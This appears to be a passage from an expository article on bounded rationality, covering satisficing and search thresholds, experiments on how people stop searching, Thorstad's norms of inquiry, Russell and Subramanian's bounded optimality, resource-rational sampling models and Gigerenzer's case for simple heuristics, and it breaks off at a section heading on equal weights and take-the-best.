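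We can calculate what satisficing achieves in a simple case. Offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each look costs 0.02. The searcher takes the first offer above a threshold t. Each look succeeds with probability 1 − t, so she needs 1/(1 − t) looks on average. The offer she accepts is, on average, halfway between t and 1, so her average result after costs is (1 + t)/2 − 0.02/(1 − t).

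| Rule | Average number of looks | Average offer taken | Cost of looking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer above 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Take the first offer above 0.70 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Take the first offer above 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Take the first offer above 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Take the first offer above 0.95 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
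| Examine 50 offers and take the best | 50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

The best threshold is 0.8. Suppose the searcher holds an offer of t. The next offer will beat it with probability 1 − t, and if it does, it will be better by (1 − t)/2 on average. The expected gain from another look is therefore (1 − t)²/2, which equals the cost of 0.02 when t is 0.8. The gain exceeds the cost when t is lower, so she should keep searching until she gets an offer of at least 0.8.

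A rough threshold does nearly as well if it is too low rather than too high. A searcher who sets hers at 0.65 loses only about 0.03 compared with the best rule. One who sets it at 0.95, equally far from 0.8, loses about seven times as much, because the number of looks she needs grows rapidly as the threshold approaches 1.

The table also bears on the Approximation Thesis. An agent with complete information would know all 50 offers and take the best one. The searcher who examines all 50 resembles that agent most closely, yet her net payoff is negative. But moving closer to a threshold of 0.8, from above or below, always improves the result. In this example, approximating an ideal helps when the ideal accounts for the cost of searching.

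### Whether satisficing is optimising under another name

One objection is that a satisficer who uses the threshold of 0.8 seems to be an ordinary maximiser who accounts for search costs, since that threshold maximises the average result after costs. Simon's 1955 paper appears to support this, because he showed how a house seller could calculate her best acceptance price for each day.

Suppose she must sell by Friday and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On each day before Friday, she should refuse any offer below what she could expect to get by waiting. On Friday she will have to take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on Thursday she should refuse anything below $15,000. If she follows that rule, she can expect $16,250 from Thursday onwards, so that is the lowest offer she should accept on Wednesday. The same reasoning gives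 about $16,950 for Tuesday.

Simon pointed out that to set her acceptance price, the seller needs virtually complete information about the probabilities of offers on all the remaining days, although once she has the price she only has to compare each day's offer with it. If she lacks that information, he suggested, she will start with a rather high price, watch what people offer, and adjust her price until she receives an offer she accepts, without calculating any probabilities. He made the same point about searching in general. If searchers knew the value of each outcome and what it would take to find more options, we could work out how persistent they ought to be, but they usually know neither. Someone who wanted to work it out anyway would also have to decide how long to spend doing so, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

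The search problem shows the difference this makes. Suppose the searcher believes that offers range from 0 to 1, but none exceeds 0.75. If she sticks to the threshold of 0.8, she will never stop. A second searcher, who knows nothing about the range, starts with an aspiration level of 0.95 and lowers it by 0.05 after every offer she refuses. She nets about 0.45, compared with the 0.58 she could have netted by knowing the range and setting the best threshold for it. If offers do range from 0 to 1, the same falling standard nets about 0.76, close to the best possible 0.80. It does poorly in some settings, such as when offers are usually excellent and searching is expensive, because a standard that starts too high wastes money.

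Simon returned to the objection in 1976, using a rule that he and three colleagues had devised for setting a factory's monthly production level. To keep the calculation short, they approximated costs with a quadratic curve, hoping that the best decision in their model would be a good one in the factory. Other analysts kept a more realistic model and stopped at a satisfactory solution because they could not compute the best one. Simon counted both approaches as satisficing. He accepted that one could formally describe them as optimising by assigning a cost and a return to computation, but this description would not supply the workable procedure that the person with the problem still needed.

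Whether a satisficer does worse than a maximiser depends largely on what both of them know. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reviewed more than 60 years of research in economics, psychology and management and found two traditions. One deals with risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. Its researchers model satisficing with the usual tools of economics and typically find it inferior to optimising. The other deals with uncertainty, where the outcomes and probabilities are not known. Its researchers often derive satisficing rules from observation, and these rules can be highly effective.

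This partly answers the objection. When the searcher knows the distribution of offers, a satisficer with the best threshold is a maximiser, and one with any other threshold does worse. When she does not know it, she has no maximising rule to follow unless she first adopts a prior over the possible distributions. A Bayesian would tell her to adopt one, but she would then have to revise it after each offer and work out the value of every possible continuation, which is the burden that satisficing was meant to remove. An observer who knows the distribution can still say how well her rule performs. Simon accepted this, and added that we usually need a broader criterion that covers both procedures to find out which is more rational.

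### How people search

To find out whether people satisfice, an experimenter needs to know which options they considered and rejected, but their final choices reveal little about that. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) got around this problem with an experiment in which students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Each amount was written out in words as a string of additions and subtractions, with three operations in some lists and seven in others. The students knew how the values were distributed and could select any option at any time.

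In the basic version, 22 students took as long as they liked and received the value of their final choice in two randomly drawn rounds. They missed the best option about 38% of the time, and their choices were worth an average of $3.12 less per round than the best option. With 40 options and seven operations, they missed it 65% of the time, and the average shortfall rose to $7.12.

A second version, with 76 students, recorded how they searched. Each student's payment depended on the option she had selected at a random moment within two minutes, and she learned the moment only afterwards. She therefore had an incentive to keep the best option she had found so far selected at all times. Most students switched almost exclusively from lower to higher values, as people would if they evaluated one option at a time. Caplin and his co-authors classed 68 of the 76 as searching this way.

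The value of the current option predicted well when these students stopped. For three-operation sums, the estimated stopping level was $9.54 with 10 options, $11.18 with 20 and $15.54 with 40. For seven-operation sums, the levels were lower, at $6.36, $9.95 and $10.84. A rule of continuing below these levels and stopping above them matched about 86% of the decisions about the easier sums and 78% of those about the harder ones, where arbitrary stopping would match 50%. The levels were estimated from the same decisions, which inflates the match, but only a little, because each condition had just one estimated level. A rule of searching for a fixed time fit the data badly, because students who found a high value at once stopped early and those who kept finding low ones searched for longer.

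Search order also mattered, as one would expect if people take the first satisfactory option. About half the students worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were more likely to miss the best option when it was near the bottom.

These results fit Simon's description, but optimal search can also mean stopping at a set level. Caplin and colleagues worked out the best stopping level for a maximiser who knows the distribution of values and the cost of examining an option. It should depend on how hard the sums are but not on the number of options, since examining another option has the same expected gain however long the list is. The students' levels rose with the length of the list. In the basic version, the level for easy sums was $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. For someone who cares only about the money, these levels would be optimal if examining an option cost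 about 32 cents in the short lists and 6 or 7 cents in the long ones, although the sums were equally difficult.

In the version with the random moment, further searching becomes less likely to affect the payment as time passes, so a maximiser should gradually lower her standard. The experimenters found no sign that the students did this within a round, although their levels were somewhat lower than in the basic version in four of the six conditions, as the theory predicts. The experimenters suggest that the students may have used a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, without tuning it finely to this one.

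Evidence from other settings is broadly similar. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked the eye movements of people choosing under time pressure. They found that people were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and that they decided when to stop looking in a way that combined features of optimal search and satisficing. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, studied hundreds of millions of moves by experienced chess players. In their model, complexity causes errors in judging how good an option is. Where satisficing and maximising led to different predictions, the moves matched those of satisficing.

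None of this establishes that satisficing is good for people. Psychologists have studied that question by comparing people who habitually look for the best option with people who settle for one that is good enough. In 2002 Barry Schwartz and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures the tendency to seek the best. People with high scores reported more regret and depression, and less happiness, than people with low scores. In 2006 Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz followed graduating students as they looked for their first jobs. High scorers found jobs with starting salaries about 20% higher, but were less satisfied with those jobs and felt worse during the search.

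Other psychologists later questioned what the scale measures. Some of its items ask whether a person finds it hard to decide, for instance when buying a present for a friend. A person can want the best and still decide easily, and people who struggle to decide may be unhappy for reasons unrelated to their standards. In 2008 Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse devised a measure that concentrated on seeking the best, and found no correlation between its scores and dissatisfaction with life. The salary figures do support longer searching, at least for people who mainly want a higher salary. But the students were not randomly assigned to search for longer, so the comparison cannot show how much any one of them would have gained by doing so.

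### Norms for inquiry

Simon wrote mainly about choice, but the same questions arise about belief. A person who wants to know whether it will rain has to decide how many forecasts to consult and how long to think about them. Epistemologists have traditionally said more about what credence she should end up with than about how she should reach it.

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that a theory of rationality for limited thinkers should give the process of reasoning at least as much attention as its results. Nobody expects a person to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be foolish to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone who could. Thorstad holds that the limits of the mind, and the time and effort thinking takes, matter in the same way. People have no duty to do reasoning that is beyond them, and it may be irrational to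 do reasoning they are capable of if the time would be better used on something else.

He borrows an example from Abelard Podgorski to show why the process comes first. Many theories of belief require a person to believe what her evidence supports as soon as she has it. Since thinking takes time, we might want to allow her a delay. The natural way to decide how long is to ask how she ought to think about the evidence and how long that takes. A norm for her belief would then depend on a norm for her deliberation.

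A person can deliberate well and still end up with incoherent credences, like Savage's bettor, who declines to compute a digit of π and settles on a credence of 0.1. Thorstad describes two ways to judge such a case. On the interpretation he attributes to Simon, whether a belief is rational depends on whether the inquiry that produced it was, so the credence of 0.1 may be rational even though the laws of probability forbid it. On the other interpretation, which Thorstad adopts for the sake of argument because it assumes less, the inquiry and the credence are assessed separately. The credence may then be irrational, but saying only that would be misleading, because the bettor could have avoided it only by wasting money on the computation.

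The second interpretation keeps coherence as a standard for credences but denies that people should always do what it takes to meet it. Thorstad is inclined to go further and sympathises with the view that there is only one kind of rationality, which takes people's limits into account, although his argument also allows for a separate, ideal kind. He thinks simple heuristics, which use only part of the evidence, are often the rational way for people to inquire.

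Carr objected that standards tailored to human limits depend on convention, because a community could have settled on different rules that served it equally well. Thorstad replies that this is true of one theory, on which the purpose of calling people rational is to coordinate whose testimony to trust. A theory of bounded rationality could instead require people to inquire in whatever way best promotes the accuracy of their own beliefs, or in whatever way brings about the most value overall. Neither requirement rests on a social agreement, so the standard itself need not be conventional. A defender of either requirement still has to settle which human limits a theory should hold fixed.

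In *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), Thorstad takes the second option and judges inquiries by the value they promote. He also denies that any norms of inquiry are specifically epistemic. In his view, whether a person should keep investigating depends on what they have most reason to do, all things considered, and the value of knowledge is one consideration among several.

Alexandra Peláez, in a Syndicate symposium on the book, objects that this leaves out what makes inquiry distinctive. Investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but a person who does it anyway can do it well, by weighing the counterevidence and checking her sources, or badly, by failing to do so. These standards seem to apply even if starting the inquiry was unwise. Peláez agrees that people may rationally settle for good-enough answers, but she thinks that an inquiry into which cereal to buy goes wrong as an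 inquiry if it strays into irrelevant matters.

Thorstad replies that an inquiry can be good or bad of its kind even if nobody ought to conduct it that way. He also thinks the cereal example counts against a special epistemic norm, because the shopper is deciding what to do, and philosophers do not usually regard the norms for such decisions as epistemic. If relevance matters to her as much as it does to a scientist, it looks like a norm for thinking in general. This is a fair reply to the example, but Peláez's careful conspiracy researcher is a harder case. She is asking what is true, and she differs from a careless researcher in how well she handles evidence. Thorstad can say that careful handling usually has better consequences, but then he has to accept that when it does not, it is no longer true that she ought to be careful.

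One aim of Thorstad's book is to show that some apparent biases result from rational inquiry. An example is anchoring and adjustment, in which a person estimates a quantity by starting from an initial figure and revising it step by step as she takes in more information. Thorstad argues that this is often a reasonable compromise between accuracy and effort. Z Quanbeck, another contributor to the symposium, objects that a demanding consequentialist standard makes this defence difficult. If a rational inquiry has to be the most valuable one available, a person who stops adjusting slightly too soon has failed to inquire rationally, even if her estimate is close and took little effort. In his earlier paper, Thorstad had described his view as a form of satisficing. Anchoring would more easily meet a standard that required only a good enough inquiry, but a defender of that standard would have to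 say how good is good enough.

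## The view that the standard is the best use of limited resources

One standard for good enough reasoning compares an inquiry with everything else the reasoner could have done with the same time and effort. She reasoned as well as she could if no alternative would have left her better off, taking into account the time and effort spent thinking. I. J. Good named this idea in 1971. He called the usual maximisation of expected utility type I rationality, and contrasted it with type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". For example, a type II bettor would not spend $50 computing a digit of π to win $10.

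Good discussed how the idea might apply to chess programs. Each step of a program's thinking takes one position and looks at the moves that could follow. A type II program would carry out whichever sequence of steps leads to the best move within the time limit. But finding that sequence requires calculating which positions to examine, and this can be harder than choosing a move. Good proposed a fairly simple rule for directing the search. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian judged the rule far from optimal and saw a deeper problem. If the standard applies to one decision at a time, nothing can justify an imperfect choice of what to think about. A rough rule can be justified only by its results over many decisions, including some that it gets wrong.

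### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian therefore applied the standard to programs rather than to single decisions. They start with a machine M, a set of environments E with a probability for each, and a utility for every course of events. The value of a program l, written V(l, M, E), is the average utility of what happens when M runs it in those environments. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value:

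l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

The standard does not need to count thinking time separately, because a program's slowness already affects its results. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move in any position, but in a tournament it would run out of time and lose. No ordinary computer can play perfectly under tournament rules, but some program must have the best expected score on a given computer, so some program always meets the standard.

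Simon had shown how to calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but he kept the rest of the satisficer's design fixed. Bounded optimality lets the whole design vary. Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with three procedures, which we can imagine a machine using to read the address on a letter. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and when it does, the machine must act on the best answer it has. The slow procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle one finishes with probability 0.5, so its expected value is 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. If the window were twenty seconds, the slow procedure would be better than the middle one, with an expected value of 0.455 compared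 with 0.375.

A simulated mail sorter had 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. When six letters arrived per minute, running the best sequence of networks beat running the best single network by about 7%, with no extra computing power. The sequence also coped better when the gaps between letters became less regular, because it usually had some answer ready.

At the time, researchers in artificial intelligence mostly worked from a different standard, which Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality. A program meets it if it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. Researchers designed such programs and then looked for shortcuts, hoping to get as close as possible to perfect rationality. This method applies the Approximation Thesis to engineering. Russell and Subramanian believed, without proof, that these designs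 may be poor starting points for finding a bounded-optimal program. A chess program can meet the standard and take 10^50 times too long to move, so the standard doesn't help a designer decide what to sacrifice for speed.

The three procedures show how their belief could be correct. With ten seconds, any program that gives the slow procedure a chance to finish is worth 0.21, so the designer does better by discarding that procedure, even though it is the most accurate. With twenty seconds, it is the right place to start. Whether the belief holds for more complicated programs therefore depends on the machine and the environment.

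A result in game theory gives another reason to doubt that the best limited reasoner is a rough copy of the ideal one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When unlimited reasoners play a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium outcome is that they defect in every round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that if the players are simple machines with few enough internal states for the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. The machines' limits make this cooperation stable, and both players do better than unlimited reasoners would.

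### A standard with some slack

Strict bounded optimality may be too demanding to yield general results, since a small change in the machine can change which program is best. Computer scientists had a similar problem comparing ordinary algorithms and solved it by ignoring constant factors. An algorithm that always takes twice as long as another counts as equally good, but one that takes ever more times as long as problems grow does not.

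Russell and Subramanian adapt this idea to define asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if there is some constant k such that, on every sufficiently complex problem, its worst result on a machine k times faster is at least as good as any other program's worst result on the original machine. The same k must work however complex the problems become. Suppose one program needs n² steps for a problem of size n and another needs 2^n. To match the first, the second needs a machine about 10 times faster when n is 10, about 2,600 times faster when n is 20, and over a million times faster when n is 30. No constant is enough, so the second program fails to meet even this weaker standard.

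The slack lets a designer build a good program without knowing how much time the program will have. The designer takes the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and runs them in order. With the three address readers, the designer runs nothing for the first deadline, the fast procedure for the next two, and the slow procedure for the fourth. A machine four times as fast as the original has the fast procedure's answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow procedure's after 2.75. So at every moment it has an answer at least as good as the original machine would have from its best program for the ten-second case.

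But a constant factor can make a large difference to a reasoner who can't get a faster machine. On the original machine, the same sequence repeats the fast procedure and would not finish the slow one until the eleventh second. The sequence's value is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, over a third less than the 0.25 that the best program achieves. The weaker standard helps an engineer who can buy a faster machine or wait for one, but a person choosing how to think with the brain she has needs something closer to the strict standard.

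### How many samples to take

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how people would make the best use of limited time. They suppose that people think by drawing mental samples. Each sample is one imagined state of the world, and states come to mind in proportion to their probability. Someone driving to the airport might imagine the traffic several times, judge each time whether the bridge or the tunnel would be quicker, and take the route that was quicker more often.

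Suppose the bridge is quicker with probability 0.7. An ideal reasoner always takes it and is right 70% of the time. A driver who draws one sample takes the bridge with probability 0.7, so she is right 58% of the time, like the people who looked for patterns in Simon's prediction task. If she draws more samples and follows the majority, she takes the bridge more often. If she takes it with probability q, she is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). Suppose also that she makes many such decisions, earns 1 for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and takes a tenth as long to draw a sample as to act.

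| Samples | Chance of choosing the better option | Chance of being right | Time per decision | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.3 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 0.42 |

Taking one sample is best, and taking three would leave her worse off than guessing at random. The full Bayesian calculation, which makes her right 70% of the time, would be worthwhile only if it took less than about a third as long as acting.

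The best number of samples depends on how long a sample takes and on what right and wrong answers earn or lose. If a sample takes a hundredth as long as an action, seven are best. If it takes a tenth as long but each wrong answer loses 1, five are best. Vul and colleagues averaged over all probabilities, treating them as equally likely, instead of fixing the probability at 0.7. One sample then makes the reasoner right 67% of the time, three make her right 70%, and knowing the probability exactly would make her right 75%. Even when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, one sample is best if it takes more than about a tenth as long as an action. The best number rises with the number of options and reached 75 in the cases they tested, but it stayed at one for a wide range of relative sampling times, even with 32 options.

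A single sample gives a very poor estimate of a probability. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that estimating the probability of an event with what he called moral certainty would take more than 25,000 observations. Someone who judged the probability of a quick bridge from one sample would put it at either 0 or 1. In Daoust's terms, she is far from the ideal in its variables but fairly close to it in value.

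Psychologists disagree about whether to call such a reasoner Bayesian. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei re-examined an experiment in which people predicted everyday quantities such as human lifespans. On average, people's predictions matched those of an ideal Bayesian, but so did those of a simple rule that uses only a few remembered cases per person. Mozer and colleagues would have counted a model with 20 samples per person as a version of the Bayesian account, but not a model with two. Vul and colleagues reply that a Bayesian for whom each sample takes time or effort would often stop at one or two. They thereby defend the number of samples, but leave open how people could draw samples from the right distribution.

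### Evidence about people

In one experiment, participants learned to tell two categories apart from examples and then sorted seven test items. Noah Goodman and colleagues later analysed the answers of more than 100 of them. The proportion of people who put each item in a category closely matched the predictions of a Bayesian model that weighs every possible rule by its probability. But the model predicted individual patterns of answers poorly. Each person seemed to have picked one or a few rules and applied them throughout, and more people picked the more probable rules.

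This suggests that people use few samples but doesn't show that they use the right number. Vul and colleagues tested for that by checking whether people take more samples when more is at stake. They reanalysed 25 studies in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur, as in the task Simon described. For each study, they calculated how much a participant could gain by always predicting the more likely outcome, and estimated from the choices people made how many samples the participants were using. The two figures were positively correlated, as their theory predicts (correlation 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). But the studies differed in much besides the stakes, and the estimate assumes that participants were sampling, so participants who paid more attention when the pay was better would produce the same pattern.

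The theory also assumes that every sample comes from the correct distribution. The sampling methods that statisticians use often need many steps to produce one such sample, so even one sample may take a long time. A reasoner with few samples can also miss rare disasters. In Russian roulette, where one chamber in six holds a bullet, three samples all miss the bullet 58% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might deliberately oversample the outcomes that matter most. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* similarly proposes that people's tendency to overestimate vivid, extreme events may be a rational use of limited time.

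This kind of explanation has become a research programme. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) try to understand human thinking as the optimal use of limited computational resources. Infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so some psychologists narrow the field by assuming limits on what the mind can do, and others by assuming that it is well adapted to its tasks. Lieder and Griffiths combine the two. A researcher asks which mechanism would serve a person best given her goal, surroundings and mental limits, and compares the behaviour it would produce with what people do. Where they differ, the researcher revises the assumptions about those limits and tries again. Lieder and Griffiths argue that such models can reconcile people's impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality.

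Anchoring, which Thorstad also defends, is one of their test cases. In their model each adjustment requires more sampling, so a person has a reason to stop before the influence of the starting figure has worn off. The model reproduces the odd finding that paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring when they came up with the starting figure themselves, but not when the experimenter gave it to them.

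### Thinking about how long to think

The standard seems to lead to the regress that Simon noticed, in which deciding how long to think is another decision that takes thought. If each choice must come from a rational choice one level up, it is unclear how anyone could begin.

In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) discusses this regress and a second paradox, which he calls the problem of rational irrationality. A traveller looks for a hotel room under $150, within five miles of a conference, with three stars and breakfast. She rejects an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, then takes the first room that qualifies, which is barely adequate and near the top of her price range. Her way of searching was sensible, but she had more reason to book the room she rejected. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation takes more effort than it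 is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational", which sounds like a contradiction.

Simon's solution was to call behaviour rational whenever it results from appropriate deliberation, which makes the booking rational. Thorstad objects that this counts too few things as mistakes. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They may have a sensible policy for deciding when to double-check, since checking every quick answer would take more effort than it saves. But their answer is still wrong, and so is the reasoning that led to it. We could not call that reasoning wrong if a good policy made everything that follows from it rational.

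Another solution is to lower the standard, so that an action is rational if its result is good enough. Thorstad objects with an example from the philosopher Michael Slote, in which a woman could sell her house for more with no extra delay or risk but declines because the lower price is good enough. Thorstad sees no reason for her to turn down money that she could at least give away. He also doubts that settling for good enough stops the regress, because a person can also deliberate about how high to set her standard.

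His own solution keeps the maximising standard and applies it separately at each level. A booking is rational if no other available booking has higher expected utility, and a way of searching is rational if no other way of searching does. The effort of thinking counts only when comparing ways of searching. The traveller searched rationally but booked irrationally, and these verdicts don't contradict each other because they concern different things. Separating the levels also answers the regress. Which room to book and how to search are different problems, each with its own best answer, so the lower problem has an answer even if she hasn't solved the higher one. There may also be only a few levels at which she has any real choice.

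Bounded optimality avoids the regress in another way. A program that spends too long deciding how long to think gets worse results, so the time spent on that decision is already counted in the program's value. Both replies work for a standard used to assess reasoning, but a person in the middle of deliberating can't use them to decide when to stop. If she tried to apply the standard herself, the regress would return. Thorstad answers that people need not apply it. They seem to regulate their thinking largely by feelings that arise as they deliberate, without forming explicit beliefs about their own methods. This description is plausible, but how far we should trust those feelings depends on how well they reflect the value of further thought.

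### Finding the best program

Even if a best program exists, finding it may be practically impossible. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian admit they cannot say which one plays chess best.

They did solve some smaller problems. In the mail sorter, there is always a best sequence that runs from less to more accurate networks. That still leaves 2^40 sequences, about a trillion, but a method that builds the solution from shorter sequences needs only on the order of a million steps. The designer runs this search once and the sorter benefits with every letter, so a long search can be worthwhile even though deliberating at length about a single letter could not be.

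Russell and Subramanian also showed that a designer who can't find the exact optimum can still come near it. Suppose she learns her procedures from experience, each within 0.02 of the quality of the best procedure of its length, and judges the quality of each to within 0.01. Her sequence will then fall short of the best possible one by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. With enough experience she can make the errors, and so the shortfall, as small as she likes. In this setting, bringing the components closer to those of the bounded ideal does guarantee a result closer to the best one. Nobody has shown the same for unrestricted programs, where Russell and Subramanian expected the strict optimum to be hard to reach. They thought learning would play a large part in the search and that the best designs might be rather arcane.

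### Whether the costs explain too much

A psychologist who is free to assume how much time or effort thinking takes can make almost any behaviour look optimal. If the driver in the table draws one sample, the psychologist can call that optimal by assuming that a sample takes between 0.03 and 0.16 of the time of an action. If the driver draws three, the psychologist can assume between 0.018 and 0.03, and if the driver guesses at random, more than 0.16.

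Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, replies with a comparison to astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They could have invented a planet to explain almost any irregularity, but they could also look for this one, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Similarly, once a researcher has inferred a cost from one gap between people and the ideal, that cost must improve predictions about other behaviour. The driver can illustrate this too. If she draws one sample when mistakes lose her nothing, the cost of a sample is at most 0.16, so she should draw at least three once each mistake loses her 1. If she still draws one, the explanation fails.

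In 1990, John Anderson proposed that an ideal reasoner would classify a new insect as stinging or harmless by considering every way of grouping the insects she has seen. Ten objects allow more than 100,000 groupings, so Anderson assumed that people keep only the most probable grouping after each new insect. Adam Sanborn, Thomas Griffiths and Daniel Navarro thought this choice arbitrary and compared several ways to approximate the ideal. Keeping 100 groupings, drawn at random according to their probabilities, came fairly close to the ideal, but keeping just one drawn the same way best matched people. People's judgments depend on the order of the examples, and they choose each grouping about as often as it is likely to be correct. Keeping one random grouping reproduced both of these departures from the ideal.

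The philosopher Thomas Icard then asked whether keeping one grouping could be the best use of limited resources. In his simulations, a reasoner who kept ten groupings did better than one who kept a single grouping, if the resources used were ignored. But keeping two instead of one improved the results so little that it would be worthwhile only if the extra time and energy were worth less than 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a correct and an incorrect prediction. Anderson's rule of always keeping the most probable grouping also did slightly better than a random draw. Icard suggested that the brain is noisy and that removing the noise would take more resources than the improvement is worth. Both suggestions are plausible, but he inferred these resource demands from the behaviour they were meant to explain. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that researchers still have to show that assuming these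 demands improves predictions elsewhere.

Researchers may assume that people make the best use of their limited resources and then mistake that assumption for a finding. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths present optimality as a tool for the experimenter but sometimes appear to claim that people actually use their resources optimally. Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) likewise trace much of what they think has gone wrong in Bayesian psychology to its reliance on rational analysis, the method Anderson introduced.

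A poor match between people and a model may also mean that the researcher started from the wrong ideal. Sanborn and his colleagues compared only ways of approximating the Bayesian calculation, but a different calculation could be the best use of limited computing power. Icard considered this possibility in *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018). Using ideas from thermodynamics and information theory, he described one plausible way that thinking could use resources, and showed that the best policy for agents who think this way is approximately Bayesian. The case for approximating the ideal therefore depends on how thinking uses resources, and experiments are needed to find out whether human thinking uses them in the way he described.

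## The view that simple rules can beat an approximated ideal

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a simple rule, or heuristic, can be more accurate than a method that uses all the available information, even when the extra information and calculation require no time or effort. They reject the usual assumption in resource-rational explanations that a simple rule is a compromise, worth making only because thinking takes time and effort.

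Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give the example of a baseball fielder running to catch a ball. He could in principle calculate where it will land from its speed, angle and spin and the wind. But if the ball is already high in the air, he can fix his gaze on it and run at whatever speed keeps the angle of his gaze constant, and he will end up where it comes down. This rule fails if the ball has just left the bat, in which case he should run so that the image of the ball rises at a constant rate.

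Ecological rationality is the view that a rule is rational when it fits the environment where it is used. Whether the fielder's rule is a good one therefore depends on the environment. Gigerenzer and his colleagues claim that there is typically a point beyond which more information or calculation lowers accuracy. They don't claim that simple rules are always best, or that people do better the less they know.

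### Small and large worlds

Leonard Savage, who posed the problem about the digit of π, had already limited the scope of expected-utility theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He compared two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Someone who followed the first literally would have to choose a single plan for the rest of her life, covering everything that might happen. Savage thought this ridiculous and pointed out that people cannot plan even a picnic that way. He proposed applying the theory to small worlds, simplified problems whose possible outcomes the agent can list beforehand. Gigerenzer, who adopted Savage's term, calls a problem a small world if the agent knows all the outcomes and their probabilities, as a roulette player does, and a large world if she does not.

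In a small world, ignoring free information makes no sense. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility can always expect to do at least as well by looking at free evidence before she chooses. The evidence either leaves her choice unchanged, in which case she loses nothing by looking, or leads her to switch to an option that she then expects to be better.

But this expectation comes from her own credences, so Good's proof does not show that she will in fact do better by using the evidence. In a large world, she may be wrong about what the evidence indicates, or she may have estimated the probabilities from a handful of cases. Gigerenzer's examples come from problems of this kind.

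### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians explain how ignoring data can help by dividing a method's expected squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

A method can give different answers when applied to different samples from the same source. Bias is the gap between the average of those answers and the truth. Variance measures how much the answers change from one sample to the next. Noise is the random variation in whatever the method is predicting, which no method can remove.

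Suppose a quantity has a true value of 1, and each observation of it has a variance of 4. One forecaster reports the average of her n observations. She is right on average, so she has no bias, and her expected squared error is just the variance of her reports, 4/n. Another forecaster ignores the data and always says 0. His answer never changes, so it has no variance, but its bias is 1, which makes his squared error 1. Her expected squared error is 4 with one observation, 2 with two, and 1 with four, so she does better than him only when she has more than four. If they were predicting the next observation instead of the true value, noise would add 4 to both their expected squared errors and leave the ranking unchanged.

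She did worse because a few noisy observations were less reliable than a guess that happened to be fairly close, even though her data were free and she used them correctly. If the true value were 3, the fixed guess would have a squared error of 9, and she would beat it with a single observation.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with curves fitted to London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew samples of 30 days, fitted polynomials of different degrees to each sample, and tested the curves on other days. Higher-degree polynomials can bend more often, so they always fitted the sample more closely. But prediction error was lowest at degree 4 and rose for higher degrees, because those curves also fitted random variation in the sample. In an artificial example where the true curve had degree 3, a degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10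 curve could match the true curve exactly.

Adding the three parts in this way works for squared errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bias and variance combine by multiplication when an answer is either right or wrong, as in choosing the larger of two cities. A consistent error then does no harm if it is too small to change the choice.

### Equal weights and take-the-best

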